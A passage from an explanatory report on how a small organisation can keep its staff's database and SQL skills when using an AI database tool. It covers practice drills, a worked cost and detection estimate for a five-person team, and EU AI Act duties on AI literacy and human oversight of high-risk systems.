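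There is less evidence of what other exercises for database students achieve. Nizamani, Devaraj and colleagues (2026), in *WIP*, describe DBWorkout, which lets students run SQL on practice databases and automatically compares the rows, columns and order of the result with the right answer. Of 170 students, 90% agreed that it helped them learn, but this is their opinion, not a test score. *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026) describes a course in which students drew database designs and could use a limited number of credits to get AI feedback in stages. No student asked for more credits. Students chose whether to use the feedback, so comparing those who did with those who didn't wouldn't show whether it helped them learn.

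### Written definitions and a test before access

An organisation can write down knowledge that only one person has, since practice doesn't protect it. The shop's developer can record in a column comment that the 300 imported orders exclude VAT, and build a view that adds the VAT. The team can also keep a short list of definitions, such as what counts as a sale, with the name of the person who decides each one and the date it was last checked.

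Such notes help the tools. ChatGPT, for example, scored higher on BIRD when it was given background notes. It is uncertain whether the notes preserve what staff know, and people may remember less once a tool looks everything up. Asking staff a few questions each month would show whether they are forgetting and might also help them remember. In data science courses, *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) found that students who practised with multiple-choice questions written by a model got 89% of a quiz right, compared with 73% for those who hadn't. The paper leaves long-term retention to later research.

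An organisation can test people without AI before giving them write access to production. For the shop, an hour on staging would be enough. The candidate would explain why a join returns 250 euros instead of 150, predict how many rows the DELETE with the misnamed column will remove, then make a change and roll it back. A second test some weeks later would show whether they had only crammed. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* used a similar delay, giving a paper test about six weeks after the lesson.

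None of the studies above examined whether such a test predicts safe work, so any pass mark is arbitrary. A candidate who fails could still have a read-only role and try again later. That places little burden on the organisation and limits the harm if the test is bad.

### A programme for a team of five

The following programme is a made-up example that nobody has tested. The shop now has an administrator, two developers, an analyst and the owner, who can't read SQL. The AI tool reads the production database under its own read-only role, and someone other than the requester must approve every write before it runs.

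| Person | May approve | Practises each month |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Changes to structure and permissions | Restore drill, review, unaided queries |
| Two developers | Changes to data, and the administrator's own changes | Review, unaided queries, and the restore drill every second month |
| Analyst | Definitions used in reports, but no writes | Review, unaided queries |
| Owner | The business effect of a change, from counts of affected rows | Comparing change summaries with requests |

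In the review exercise, the four people who read SQL each judge ten statements. Three of the statements are faulty, but the reviewers aren't told how many. Each person also writes three queries without AI. The administrator and one developer take turns leading the drill, so the shop can recover its data when either of them is on holiday.

| Monthly activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Restore drill, two people for two hours | 4 |
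| Review exercise, four people for one hour | 4 |
| Unaided queries, four people for one hour | 4 |
| Owner's comparison of summaries and requests | 1 |
| Updating definitions and answering questions on them, five people for half an hour | 2.5 |
| Preparing and marking the exercises | 3 |
| Total | 18.5 |

If each person works 160 hours a month, this is 2.3% of the team's time, or 222 hours a year. Setup might take another 40 hours, mostly to document the schema and build a test data set.

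Three measures can show a decline. The first is the share of planted errors the team catches, along with the share of correct statements it wrongly rejects. A single month of results is weak evidence about one reviewer. Someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch all three of a month's planted errors in about half of the months, and one or none in about one month in ten. Over half a year, the four reviewers together have 72 chances to catch a planted error, which is enough to notice a large change in the team.

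The accuracy of unaided queries works the same way. If the team gets 60 of 72 right in one half-year and 48 of 72 in the next, the drop is probably real, provided the questions were equally difficult. The team doesn't need to average restore times. If a drill fails or takes a whole day, the team should fix the cause before the next one.

The hours in the table are guesses, and the FAA would object to using them as a quota. If nothing declines over a year, the team can try practising less. If unaided accuracy falls, the analyst and developers could write more of the ordinary reports by hand.

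The programme may also take more time than it saves. If an accidental deletion takes up a week of everyone's time, about 200 hours, the programme would have to prevent roughly one a year to make up for the time spent on it, although it should also catch some silent errors. A separate role for the tool and a backup in another account take a few hours to set up and prevent or limit most of this damage. A small business should do those first, then add the restore drill, which also tests the backup.

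### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two duties on staff competence, which apply to different systems. Both fall on "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines deployers as people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. An organisation in the EU that runs an AI database tool is therefore a deployer.

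Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems. From February 2025 it required deployers to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff as best they could, according to Data Protection Report (2025). The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened this requirement. Since 27 July 2026, deployers have only had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. National market surveillance authorities supervise compliance, according to the European Commission.

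The measures must still take into account what staff already know and how they use the system. A general course on chatbots seems a poor fit for someone who approves DELETE statements, but the Act doesn't mention SQL or require a test.

The stricter duty applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose and use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A tool that counts the shop's orders is very unlikely to be high-risk, but the same tool could be if the owner used it to rank job applicants from a table of CVs.

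The Omnibus postponed this duty without changing its wording. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

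Under Article 14, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the makers of high-risk systems have a related duty to enable overseers to understand a system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that this focus on the maker neglects causes of the bias that lie in a system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, a warning in the manual does little to help an employee who has to approve 50 statements in a morning.

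IAPP reports that companies often treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of competent oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for approving a change. Dated results from restore drills and unaided tests would be better evidence that the person is competent to do so, though the Act doesn't require any such record.
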